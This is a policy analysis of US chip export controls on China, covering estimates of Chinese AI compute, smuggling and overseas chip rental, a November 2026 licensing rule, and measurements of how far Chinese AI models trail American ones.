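ChinaTalk's total of about 2.8 million H100-equivalents is about 14% of the roughly 20 million that the leading chip designers had sold worldwide. This share is higher than Epoch AI's 10% because it includes chips outside China. About 1.8 million were in China, or 9% of the world total, which roughly agrees with Epoch AI's count. A second ChinaTalk writer also arrived at about 2.8 million by working backwards from the compute that Chinese models need. ChinaTalk considers the figure accurate only to within a factor of ten.

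The design of the rules strongly affected how much computing power China could buy legally. The first controls, in October 2022, limited both a chip's arithmetic and the speed of its connections to other chips. Nvidia responded with the H800, which had slower connections but did arithmetic about as fast as the H100, and Chinese customers bought about 116,000 of them in a year. After Washington tightened the arithmetic limit in October 2023, Nvidia offered the much weaker H20. Chinese customers bought about 1.5 million H20s, equivalent to only 224,000 H100s.

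That conversion understates the H20's usefulness, because an H100-equivalent measures only arithmetic speed. Running a finished model often depends more on how quickly the chip can read its memory, which the H20 may do faster than an H100.

Huawei made more than three quarters of the compute in the "Chinese-made" row. By rated performance, it has overtaken Nvidia as the largest source of compute in China, according to Epoch AI. But many of these chips contain foreign parts. When engineers took apart an Ascend 910C, Huawei's best chip of 2025, they found processors from TSMC and memory from South Korea. Huawei had stockpiled or smuggled such parts, and it now has to replace them.

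### What limits Chinese production

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million. The average Nvidia chip also does almost seven times as much arithmetic as the average Huawei chip. Huawei's output is therefore equivalent to 880,000 Nvidia H100 chips, less than 4% of Nvidia's 23 million. Even at the end of Epoch AI's uncertainty range most favourable to Huawei, the figure is only 6%.

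Lithography explains much of the difference between the chips. Huawei's manufacturer, SMIC, cannot buy the most advanced machines, so it prints fine patterns with older ones by exposing the same layer several times. This is slow and adds chances for error. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre. The TSMC process for Nvidia's newest chips fits 224 million, and Epoch AI expects TSMC to keep this twofold advantage until at least 2030.

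Huawei could compensate with larger pieces of silicon, but a larger piece is more likely to contain a defect. For its 2026 model, the Ascend 950, it instead shrank each of the two processors from about 665 to 400 square millimetres. Epoch AI thinks it did so because SMIC would have made too many defective large ones.

Memory is the tighter limit for now. Chinese companies bought more than 10 million stacks of foreign high-bandwidth memory before the controls of December 2024, enough for one to two million Ascend chips. Epoch AI expects that stockpile to run out in 2026. Only about 240,000 of the chips Huawei makes this year will have Chinese high-bandwidth memory. Another 750,000 will use a slower and more plentiful type, and the rest depend on the stockpile or smuggling. If Huawei had to rely on Chinese high-bandwidth memory alone, its output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

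China's memory makers are expanding quickly, but Nvidia's chips are improving too. In 2026 Nvidia has about 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Chinese factories can supply to Huawei, and it gets 2.7 times as much compute from each gigabyte, which gives it nearly 200 times as much compute overall. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's memory advantage to shrink to 11 times by 2028 and its advantage in compute per gigabyte to grow to nine times, which would still leave it with about 100 times as much compute.

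Epoch AI also calculates that if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic memory supply in 2028, its output would rise from just under 1 million H100-equivalents to about 11 million. Smuggling on that scale is implausible, since the memory would cost over $40 billion, but the calculation gives a rough idea of how much computing power the memory controls keep from China. If Huawei could buy that much memory openly, and SMIC could make enough processors to go with it, China might gain 10 million H100-equivalents a year.

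The outlook for 2030 is less reassuring for supporters of the controls, because Chinese companies could do a great deal with domestic chips while remaining far behind in relative terms. On optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory production, Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents that year. That would be at most 18% of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028, but four to six times all the compute ChinaTalk counted in 2026.

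Huawei's chips probably deliver less in practice than these figures imply, because its programming software is much less mature than Nvidia's CUDA. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips, could not complete a run even with Huawei's engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia chips. Even so, TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026) describes a planned data centre with at least 160,000 Ascend 950 chips, in the version that uses high-bandwidth memory. This would take half of the roughly 320,000 that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026, and provide about 80,000 H100-equivalents.

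A Huawei site in the same region is already about that size. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates its capacity from satellite images. Because AI chips produce a lot of heat, Cottier and Bye counted and measured the cooling units on each building to work out how much computer equipment the units could cool. They left out one part of the campus because its roofs had too few cooling towers for modern AI servers. Elsewhere, moving fans and water vapour over a tower suggested that buildings were in use.

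Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* combines an estimate of the Horinger data centre's power with Huawei's sales records, and concludes that about 105,000 Ascend 910C and 8,000 older chips were running there in November. Their combined computing power equals that of 81,000 H100s, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. The range is wide partly because the chips inside can't be identified from above. Horinger is one of the largest AI data centres in China, but it has only about 7% of the compute of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The paper projects that Horinger will grow to 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028. One site is weak evidence of the national total, since Huawei could spread its chips over many medium-sized buildings, but the Horinger estimate is consistent with estimates of Huawei's chip production. Horinger alone had used about 11% of all the 910Cs available.

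### Estimating the smuggling

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives the most detailed estimate of smuggling, a median of 660,000 H100-equivalents through the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That median would be roughly a third of the compute inside China but only 3% of the world's. For comparison, Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that Broadcom shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of Google's AI chips in the third quarter of 2026.

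Epoch AI estimated both how many smuggled chips left the legal supply chain and how many reached buyers in China.

To estimate diversion, Epoch AI listed every case in which prosecutors or journalists alleged that chips had gone missing or been sent to China in 2024 and 2025. These cases involved about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI reduced this total to allow for false allegations and chips that never arrived, then scaled it up to allow for undetected smuggling. The result was a median of 530,000 and a range of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

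Most of that range comes from uncertainty about the detection rate, the share of smuggling that has been discovered. If 140,000 of the 282,000 alleged H100-equivalents really reached China, the true total is 175,000 at a detection rate of 80%, 560,000 at 25%, and 1.4 million at 10%. Epoch AI's median estimate of the rate is about 25%, based partly on how often authorities detect tax evasion and corporate fraud. It gives the range for the rate as 10% to 80% in its main text and 10% to 60% in a note.

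Those crimes are only loosely comparable to chip smuggling. Epoch AI argues that chip smuggling should be easier to detect than drug smuggling because catching one regular smuggler also exposes past shipments. That seems reasonable, but it does not establish whether the detection rate is closer to 15% or 50%, and the total differs more than threefold between those rates.

The resale estimate starts from the number of sellers in China. Trading in these chips is legal there, so sellers can advertise, and American newspapers found between 70 and 100 sellers in 2024. Epoch AI multiplied the number of sellers by the number of chips each might sell in a year, about 200 to 12,000, with a higher maximum for the months in 2025 when the US government blocked the H20. It then added an allowance for buyers who arranged their own imports. The resulting median was 700,000, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3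 million.

Epoch AI then averaged the two estimates, giving the diversion estimate more weight. The combined range starts at 290,000, higher than the low end of either original range, because a very low draw from one estimate rarely coincides with a very low draw from the other. This calculation treats the estimates as independent, but several of the same smugglers appear in both sets of evidence, so the real uncertainty is probably somewhat wider than the published range.

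Two other estimates are lower, although all the ranges overlap. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, covered only 2024, and ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure to estimate 2025. The table shows Epoch AI's comparison of the estimates, in smuggled H100-equivalents.

| | CNAS | ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 103,000 (13,000 to 599,000) | uses CNAS | 159,000 (64,000 to 419,000) |
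| 2025 | not covered | 312,000 (176,000 to 565,000) | 480,000 (189,000 to 1.3 million) |
| Both years | not covered | 452,000 (194,000 to 1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000 to 1.6 million) |

The estimates agree more on the number of smuggled chips than on their computing power. Epoch AI thinks smugglers carried more of the newest models, and that about half of the chips in 2025 were from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, each about as powerful as 2.5 H100s. The agreement on numbers is weaker evidence than it seems, because Epoch AI borrowed much of the CNAS method for its resale estimate. The estimates also change with the news. ChinaTalk raised its median for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 after prosecutors announced the Supermicro case.

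Trade statistics can point to smuggling even when no one is caught. In September 2026 Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, compared Chinese and Malaysian trade records for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. One possible explanation is that exporters hid the destination from Malaysian officials, while importers had no reason to hide the servers' origin from Chinese customs.

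At the prices in the Supermicro case, the missing $3.2 billion would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents, a little over a quarter of Epoch AI's median estimate. This supports the view that smuggling was large, but the figure covers only one route, and some of the servers may have been ordinary ones or may also appear in the alleged cases.

Smuggling may have grown since. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells data on the chip industry, found at least $11 billion of suspicious server trade in 2026. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) points to the average price of servers arriving from Malaysia and Indonesia, $350,000 to $450,000 each, far more than an ordinary server costs. If all of these were AI servers at Supermicro prices, they would add about 600,000 H100-equivalents in one year, almost as much as Epoch AI's total for the previous two years.

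SemiAnalysis also says China has more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips. At the power needs Woodward and Rogoyski give for a large cluster, that would be roughly 0.8 to 1.2 million chips, about twice Epoch AI's count for the end of 2025. Most of the data behind SemiAnalysis's figure is private, so outsiders cannot check it.

### The Supermicro and Megaspeed cases

Two cases account for almost nine tenths of the compute on Epoch AI's list of alleged diversions, and neither is settled.

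In March 2026, US prosecutors charged a co-founder of the American server maker Supermicro with smuggling AI servers to China. They allege that Supermicro employees arranged $2.5 billion of sales to a company in Southeast Asia that passed most of the servers on to China through brokers. The indictment traces $510 million worth to China, all within a few weeks in April and May 2025. Prosecutors also allege that the buyer could not have stored or used most of what it ordered.

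Press reports identify the buyer as OBON, a company in Bangkok. Grunewald (2026) points out in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* that the servers would need more than 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity, while all of Thailand has a few hundred. Most of the servers are therefore unlikely to have stayed in Thailand, though this does not prove who knew where they were going.

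Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company with close ties to China, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth $4.6 billion, between 2023 and November 2025. It rented many of them to Alibaba and other Chinese companies from data centres in Southeast Asia, which was generally legal. But when Nvidia audited Megaspeed in late 2025 at the US government's request, it could not find about 50,000 of the chips.

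Megaspeed denies smuggling. Nvidia later said it had visited more warehouses and identified "substantially" all of the chips, but it did not say how many it found there. Nvidia sold the chips, so it has an interest in showing that they were not diverted, and American officials still suspect that some went to China. If none did, Epoch AI's list of alleged diversions would shrink from 282,000 to about 171,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch's final estimate would fall by less, because its model already accounts for the possibility that Megaspeed smuggled nothing.

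Other reports suggest a larger total. The Information, citing two unnamed people, reported that a Megaspeed executive helped Chinese companies bring about 240,000 banned Nvidia chips into China. It is unclear how many of these were Megaspeed's own. If the report is accurate, one intermediary helped move half as many chips as Epoch AI estimated for all smugglers through 2025, and investigators had missed a great deal.

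Smaller routes are harder to count. In *Covert Compute*, Kondi (2026) used procurement and trade records to trace restricted chips that probably reached Chinese buyers, including universities. According to Chinese financing documents cited by Grunewald, Moonshot rents banned Nvidia servers inside China from a drone distributor, which got them from a firm owned by an online liquor shop. Moonshot disputes the documents.

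### Chips rented abroad

Renting is probably China's largest source of compute, and ChinaTalk considers it the least certain part of its count. Its estimate starts with known projects, mainly in Southeast Asia, the largest being a cluster Oracle runs for ByteDance in Johor, Malaysia. It then adds ranges for data centres in America, Europe and the rest of Asia, and multiplies the result to allow for unreported rentals. ChinaTalk asked the four big American cloud companies how much of their compute served Chinese customers, and none would answer.

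Until November 2026, American rules restricted who owned a chip much more than who used it. Since November 2023, exporters had needed a licence to send advanced chips to a Chinese company's subsidiary anywhere in the world. Some exporters thought the requirement had lapsed when the Trump administration dropped the Diffusion Rule, and in May 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security told them it still applied, as Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains. But a Chinese developer could usually rent chips legally if a Malaysian or American company owned them.

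When a Chinese company trains a model on rented chips abroad, the heavy traffic is between chips in the same building, and a researcher in Beijing only has to send instructions and receive results. ChinaTalk's argument that signals take too long to travel between China and the data centre for large training runs is therefore unconvincing. Restrictions on taking Chinese users' data abroad may be a bigger obstacle. American officials evidently took the possibility of training on rented chips seriously. Stanciuc (2026) reported in August, in *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips*, that they had begun mapping how Chinese developers got rented chips after the release of Moonshot's Kimi K3 drew attention to the practice.

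### The rule of 19 November 2026

The new rule is meant to control who uses advanced chips as well as who owns them. A supplier now needs a licence to send these chips to a data centre anywhere outside the United States if it knows that the data centre will provide "significant" compute to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China. The rule also applies to Macau and to other countries under an American arms embargo.

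The threshold is 12,000,000 units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. Nvidia rates the H100 at about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its total processing performance is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. The threshold is therefore equivalent to about 758 H100s, or roughly four of Nvidia's newer 72-chip Blackwell racks.

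This is a low limit. To keep the roughly one million H100-equivalents that ChinaTalk thinks they rent, Chinese companies would have to spread them across about 1,350 separate data centres, each just under the threshold. An operator cannot avoid the limit by dividing one large cluster between buildings, because the rule adds together data centres that share work over a network. The rule also covers chips that a data centre bought for other customers and later turned over to Chinese ones. Morrison Foerster notes that operators already serving Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".

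The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, whoever the customer is, because the Bureau considers these countries likely routes for smuggling. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the supplier reports the shipment. Oracle could presumably still equip its own data centres in Malaysia without a country licence, but it would need a licence under the data-centre rule to keep expanding for ByteDance.

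Another provision requires foundries and packaging companies to run stricter checks on chip designers. This matters because TSMC reportedly made many of the processors in Huawei's 910C.

The rule seems to have had an effect before anyone enforced it. According to Nanos and colleagues, Nvidia has reportedly told the companies that assemble its AI servers to stop shipping to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia. Some data-centre operators with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their chips, and banks had suspended loans for related projects. If Chinese companies lost all their rented capacity, ChinaTalk's total would fall by more than a third.

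Chinese companies are unlikely to lose all the computing power they rent. The Bureau can grant licences, and a supplier needs one only if it knows who the customers are, so Chinese companies have a reason to rent through intermediaries. Nanos and colleagues wrote in December that Chinese companies could still legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad. Stricter limits on renting will also make smuggling more profitable, as the H20 ban seems to have done in 2025.

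### What China would have had without controls

These estimates measure the compute China has. Working out how much the controls keep from it requires comparing that amount with what China would have if it could buy freely, which nobody can observe.

The gap in computing power between the United States and China is a poor measure of how much the export controls keep from China. Since 2022 the United States has gained about seven times as much AI compute as China, but American companies also spent five to ten times as much on data centres, which alone could produce a gap of about that size. The controls also affect spending, however, because Chinese companies cannot buy chips that nobody may sell them. It is hard to tell how much more they would have spent without the controls.

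A narrower estimate counts only the H20. Chinese buyers paid almost $18 billion for H20s between 2024 and April 2025 and received about 220,000 H100-equivalents. In several of the smuggling cases that Epoch AI lists, H100s cost about $25,000 each before resale. At that price, the same money would have bought 720,000 H100s. By this estimate, the controls kept 500,000 H100-equivalents from China, more than a quarter of the total that ChinaTalk found in the country. The loss was smaller for running models because the H20 has fast memory, and Nvidia might not have had 720,000 H100s to spare.

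Because chip supply is limited, sales to China also affect how much compute the United States has. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, argues that the United States loses more compute than China gains from each H200 it exports, because the same factory capacity could make newer and more powerful chips for American buyers. If so, controls widen the gap by increasing American compute as well as limiting China's, but the American gain occurs only while factories are running at full capacity.

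The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that receiving three million H200s in 2026 would give China more compute than its own factories could produce until 2028 or 2029. Because an H200 does arithmetic as fast as an H100, this would also exceed everything in ChinaTalk's count. But Beijing has been holding back such imports, and Grunewald estimates that only about 40,000 licensed H200s have reached the mainland.

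The separate losses also can't be added together. With free access to Nvidia's chips, Chinese companies would have bought fewer from Huawei, had little reason to pay smugglers, and probably rented less in Malaysia. Some of the 2.8 million H100-equivalents they have now therefore substitute for Nvidia chips they would otherwise have bought, so the net effect of the controls is smaller than the number of chips Washington has blocked.

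## How far less computing power means weaker AI models

Since 2022 China has gained about a seventh as much AI compute as the United States, yet its best models have usually trailed by less than a year. Critics of export controls see this as evidence that the controls achieve little. Anthropic expects the effect to appear later, as the shortage builds up.

### How researchers count a gap in months

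Epoch AI measures how far Chinese models trail American ones by taking the best Chinese score on its capabilities index on a given day and finding the last date when the leading American model was no better. By this measure, the gap averaged seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025, with a minimum of four. The maximum was 14 months, because OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and no Chinese model passed it until May 2024.

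The gap grows by a day every day until a Chinese developer releases a better model, and then it drops. Measurements taken on the day of a big Chinese launch therefore tend to understate the average gap.

The index uses item response theory, a technique from school testing. It gives each model an ability score and each task a difficulty score, and a model whose ability equals a task's difficulty should succeed half the time. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) uses a similar method on a scale where 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten. In its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) gave the Chinese model 800 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 1,260. On a task that DeepSeek's model solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time. DeepSeek's model performed about as well as the eight-month-old GPT-5, so CAISI put the gap at about eight months.

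These figures are all backward-looking. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026), also estimates how long China would need to match the highest-scoring American model. By the usual backward measure, Moonshot's Kimi K3 was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind in July 2026. But on current trends, Chinese developers would match Anthropic's Mythos Preview about 9 to 11 months after its April announcement. A government preparing its defences needs the forward estimate, although it is less certain because it is an extrapolation.

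### The main measurements

Two government assessments cover only hacking. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared open-weight models with older closed ones in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, then tested Kimi K3 in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Other published figures are percentages. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) cites one from Stanford University's AI Index and one from Bloomberg Intelligence, a research service.

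| Measurement | Date | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, Chinese against American models | 2023 to 2025 | 7 months on average, range 4 to 14 |
| Epoch AI, open-weight against closed models | January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on a stricter rule |
| Stanford, user preferences | March 2026 | 2.7% |
| CAISI, DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2026 | About 8 months |
| AISI, hacking tasks | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
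| scaling01, Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| UK AISI and CAISI, Kimi K3 writing software exploits | July 2026 | Full control of the target in 0 of 41 tasks, against 20 for the best American models |
| Bloomberg Intelligence | October 2026 | About 3% |

Epoch AI's comparison of open-weight and closed models is close to a comparison of China and the United States, because nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight. Epoch AI puts the gap at four months, counting an open model as having caught up unless the older closed model is better by more than statistical error. If the open model has to score higher, the gap is six months.

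Much of the remaining disagreement comes from the choice of test. DeepSeek V4 Pro came close to GPT-5.5 on well-known public benchmarks, with 90% against 96% on graduate-level science questions and 97% against 100% on a mathematics contest. It fell far behind on two benchmarks whose questions are not public, scoring 46% against 79% on abstract puzzles and 44% against 78% on translating software between programming languages. Developers can tune a model to a public test, and Epoch AI says open-weight models tend to do worse on private ones. Gaps are also harder to see when scores are very high.

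Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks for which Moonshot published results. But 24 of the 35 tested vision or work as an agent, none tested hacking, and the mathematics was fairly light. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, Kimi K3 was still behind GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old. SPAR Research's *Close, But How Close?* (2026) found that developers' self-reported scores were about five percentage points higher than independent ones, with no significant difference between American and Chinese companies.

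In preference rankings, users see two answers to their own question and vote for the better one, so a model gets no credit for solving problems that few users pose. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 came first in Arena's front-end coding test, ahead of Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Skill at building attractive web pages is useful, but it is weak evidence that a model can find flaws in a browser.

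Stanford's 2.7% gap is also less precise than it sounds. Top models on such leaderboards score around 1,500 points, so 2.7% is about 40 points. On the usual scale, that means users prefer the American model about 56% of the time. Converting this gap into months requires knowing how quickly scores rise.

The testers have interests too, since CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which also enforces the chip controls, and China Daily is a state newspaper. But CAISI chose its benchmarks before seeing the results, and it reproduced one of DeepSeek's own scores to check that it was running the model properly. DeepSeek itself wrote that V4 trailed the frontier by about three to six months, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*.

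A gap of four to eight months between Chinese and American models fits most of the evidence up to July 2026, with a smaller gap in everyday coding and probably a larger one in advanced hacking. Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* reports that Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote in July that China had "caught up in frontier AI". The writer Zvi Mowshowitz disagreed in *On Kimi K3, Its Capabilities and Related Discontents*, putting Kimi K3 at least four months behind and guessing six, and the harder tests support his view.

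### Why the gap is months and not years

Even a large difference in compute corresponds to a fairly short time, because the leader's effective compute grows about 10.5-fold a year. This rate combines Aschenbrenner's figure of a threefold yearly gain from better algorithms with the 3.5-fold yearly growth in training costs.

Suppose the laggard has equally good methods but only 1/r of the leader's compute. The leader was then at the laggard's present level log(r) ÷ log(10.5) years ago:

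| Leader's advantage in compute | Expected gap |
|---|---|
| 7 times | 10 months |
| 14 times | 13 to 14 months |
| 110 times | 24 months |

This crude calculation assumes that training runs differ in size as much as national totals do, and it understates growth in compute because chips have become cheaper for the same work. Still, it suggests that a sevenfold advantage in compute should produce a gap of less than a year, and that halving China's compute would add only three or four months to the gap. The 24-month lead at the top of Anthropic's projection would require a roughly 110-fold advantage, unless Chinese developers also fell behind in their methods.

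The measured gap is somewhat smaller than ten months, so something else must be helping China. The discrepancy looks larger in a comparison of individual models. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 16 times as much compute to train GPT-5 as Moonshot used for Kimi K2 Thinking, though it labels the GPT-5 figure speculative. By the same formula, Moonshot's model should have been about 14 months behind when it came out in November 2025, but it was just under seven months behind on Epoch AI's index.

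A single training run needs only a small share of a country's computing power. Epoch AI estimates that training Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, took 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations. About 5,600 H100s could do that in a month, at a realistic 400 trillion operations a second each. That is 0.2% of the 2.8 million H100-equivalents ChinaTalk counted. Failed runs and experiments need much more, but a national shortage does not prevent a well-funded laboratory from gathering enough chips to train a competitive model.

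Language models use a mechanism called attention, which compares each piece of text with all the others, so doubling the text roughly quadruples the comparisons. *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) quotes the chip analyst Brendan Burke as saying that Chinese laboratories cut this work by about a factor of ten because they had less computing power.

The savings are real, but both countries have made much of the same progress in efficiency. Kimi K2 Thinking scored about 20 points higher than GPT-4 on Epoch AI's index with a fifth of the training compute. OpenAI's own open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, beat GPT-4 by about 15 points with slightly less than a quarter of the compute. Alibaba did somewhat better than OpenAI with the same amount of compute in the summer of 2025, but OpenAI had little reason to put its best methods into a model it was giving away.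 Chinese developers also publish many of their methods, so American companies can apply them to far more chips.

The effects of talent and published research are harder to test. Four Chinese companies, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai, have come close to the frontier, which suggests that the necessary skills are widespread. A follower also knows which approaches worked for the leader and can skip many of the failures. This could explain why China stays close behind, but it would not help Chinese developers take the lead.

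**Copying.** In September 2026 the FBI and two other American agencies accused six Chinese companies of large-scale distillation, which here means training on American models' answers. Beijing called the accusations groundless. Kimi K3's uneven results are consistent with distillation. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that it may explain the model's weak hacking scores, since American companies restrict what their models will say about hacking. But Moonshot may not have trained Kimi K3 for hacking, and GLM-5.2 was only four months behind on AISI's shorter hacking tasks.

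Fast general progress and the concentration of chips probably explain most of why the gap is under a year. Efficiency and copying are the most likely reasons for the last few months, but the benchmark data cannot separate their effects.

### Whether the gap grew after the controls

If chip controls quickly weakened Chinese models, those models should have fallen further behind the leading ones after October 2022, and again after the rules were tightened in October 2023. The gap did grow during 2023 and early 2024, but mainly because GPT-4 was such a large advance, and Chinese companies could still legally buy the powerful H800 chip for most of 2023. After May 2024, with the stricter controls in force, the gap narrowed. It was about eight months at the end of 2025, because no Chinese model had passed OpenAI's o3, released that April. By July 2026, Kimi K3 had reduced it to about five months.

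The gap in hacking ability shows a similar trend. AISI measured it at 6 to 10 months for most of 2025 and 4 to 7 months in mid-2026. However, the American models it matched with the Chinese ones were released no later than February 2026. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 came later and made some of the largest advances AISI had seen, and AISI does not assume that open-weight models will repeat those advances as quickly.

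The percentage gap fell faster. Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 10% to 15% over the previous year, 9% in May and 6% in June, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). DeepSeek's September release then brought it down to about 3%. In late November, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation. This is a forecast, and measurements so far show no lasting increase in the gap following the controls.

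This is weaker evidence against the controls than it looks. Without the controls, Chinese models might have caught up, and Chinese companies have been using stockpiled, smuggled and rented chips during these years. Huawei's stock of foreign memory, for example, was expected to last into 2026, so the memory controls of December 2024 have had little time to affect finished models.

Comparisons of public models can also miss part of the American lead. Anthropic's employees had Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, but the public didn't get a comparable model, Fable 5, until 9 June. A comparison of public releases would date that advance three and a half months late. Chinese developers may hold models back too, but they generally do less safety testing before release.

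### Why the gap could still grow

A developer with few chips has to divide them between serving customers, running experiments and training the next model, so a popular product leaves fewer for research. The problem is smaller if its models are cheap to run. At advertised prices, AISI's simulated network attack cost about $85 to run with Anthropic's Opus models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. But these prices may not reflect running costs, and scaling01 thinks Kimi K3 reasons less efficiently than its American competitors.

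Gradient Flow's *China's AI Strengths Are Real. So Are the Structural Drags Behind Them* argues that chip shortages slow the cycle of experiments and that the delays compound. A laboratory that tests fewer ideas this year starts next year with worse methods as well as fewer chips. The gap calculation above assumes equally good methods, so if the laggard's methods were worse, the gap would grow even if the ratio of compute stayed the same.

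AI that does AI research would strengthen this effect, because chips could then run AI researchers as well as experiments. According to Gradient Flow, the American lead is largest in coding agents, the tools most useful for such work, and shows no sign of closing. But China's Kimi K3 matched Fable 5 at writing the low-level code that makes AI chips run efficiently, which is also valuable in research. Chinese laboratories could also automate research, though they can run fewer copies of their models.

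If AI improves twice as fast, a six-month gap also covers twice as much improvement. American models could therefore pull further ahead in what they can do even if the gap in months stayed the same or shrank.

Trend lines from scaling01 show China overtaking the United States in late 2027 on the Artificial Analysis index, which gives 58% of its weight to agents and short coding problems, but on Epoch AI's index the lines never cross. Anthropic was gaining about 25 points a year on Epoch AI's index, compared with 16 for Z.ai and 14 each for Moonshot and OpenAI, so the American lead in these projections depends heavily on Anthropic. Epoch AI's index is the better guide to general ability because it accounts for the difficulty of each test, but a few months of data cannot support a forecast to 2028.

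The hardware needed for very large models may be a more direct obstacle. One commenter on Mowshowitz's essay argued that a model of the Mythos class probably needs either larger groups of tightly connected chips or the next generation of high-bandwidth memory. China has trouble getting either. If the commenter is right, Chinese developers could keep up for several model generations and then fall behind abruptly. Better engineering has overcome supposed hardware limits before, so this remains a guess.

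If the gap widens, export controls would be only part of the cause. Kyle Chan, a researcher on Chinese technology, says in Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* that Chinese laboratories also lack capital. Alibaba plans to invest about $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft alone spent about $80 billion in 2025.

### What Chinese developers say, and what Beijing wants

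Tang Jie, who co-founded Z.ai and teaches at Tsinghua University, warned that the gap "may in fact be widening", according to eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US*. Tang's reason was that American companies keep many of their strongest models unreleased, while Chinese companies publish theirs. Tang also told China Daily that China still had to catch up in advanced chips and basic AI design. A laboratory founder who wants more state support has a reason to stress the shortage, but the point about unreleased models fits what happened with Mythos Preview.

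Zhang Yaqin, who founded Tsinghua's AI industry institute, is more optimistic, saying that China was two to three years behind before DeepSeek's breakthrough and is now two to three months behind. Neither number matches Epoch AI's data, in which the gap never exceeded 14 months after the start of 2023 and was still more than three months in the summer of 2026. Yu Xiaohui, a former head of a state research academy, described a problem that chip counts would miss: Chinese chips use several incompatible software systems, so developers spend time adapting their models to each one, and some of the computing power China has built does less than it should.

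China's government may care less than the US government about having the most advanced AI models. In testimony to Congress in April 2026, Chan described national programmes, including one called AI Plus, that aim to bring AI into manufacturing, health care, scientific research and government services. The German broadcaster DW similarly says that Chinese companies responded to chip controls by focusing on open models built with "good enough" technology.

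For that purpose, being six months behind may matter little. The AI measurement company Larridin told Osmonbekov that Chinese models did reasonably well on about 75% of the engineering tasks it tracks, at a fifth of the price of American models. In the month to early October, DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash was the most-used model on OpenRouter. But widespread use also requires chips, and a country whose models are good enough for factories can still be at a disadvantage in hacking, where the attacker's or defender's best model may decide the outcome. Chinese companies also do not all share the government's priorities. Moonshot made Kimi K3 almost twice the size of DeepSeek V4, which would be an expensive choice if it only wanted a cheap model for everyday work.

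## Whether models and research secrets can be kept from a rival

Export controls limit the computing power a rival can buy, but a rival needs less of it if it can take what American companies have already produced. It could copy a model's weights, learn the research ideas behind the model, or train its own model on the original's answers. A company can protect a file of weights fairly well. Ideas are harder to protect because employees know them, and answers are harder to protect because the company sells them to almost anyone with an account.

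### Guarding the weights

Security researchers at RAND grade protection on five levels, according to the attacker it should stop. They devised the scale for model weights in 2024, and *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extended it to research ideas.

| Level | Attacker the defences should stop | Size of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur | One person for several days, with up to $1,000 |
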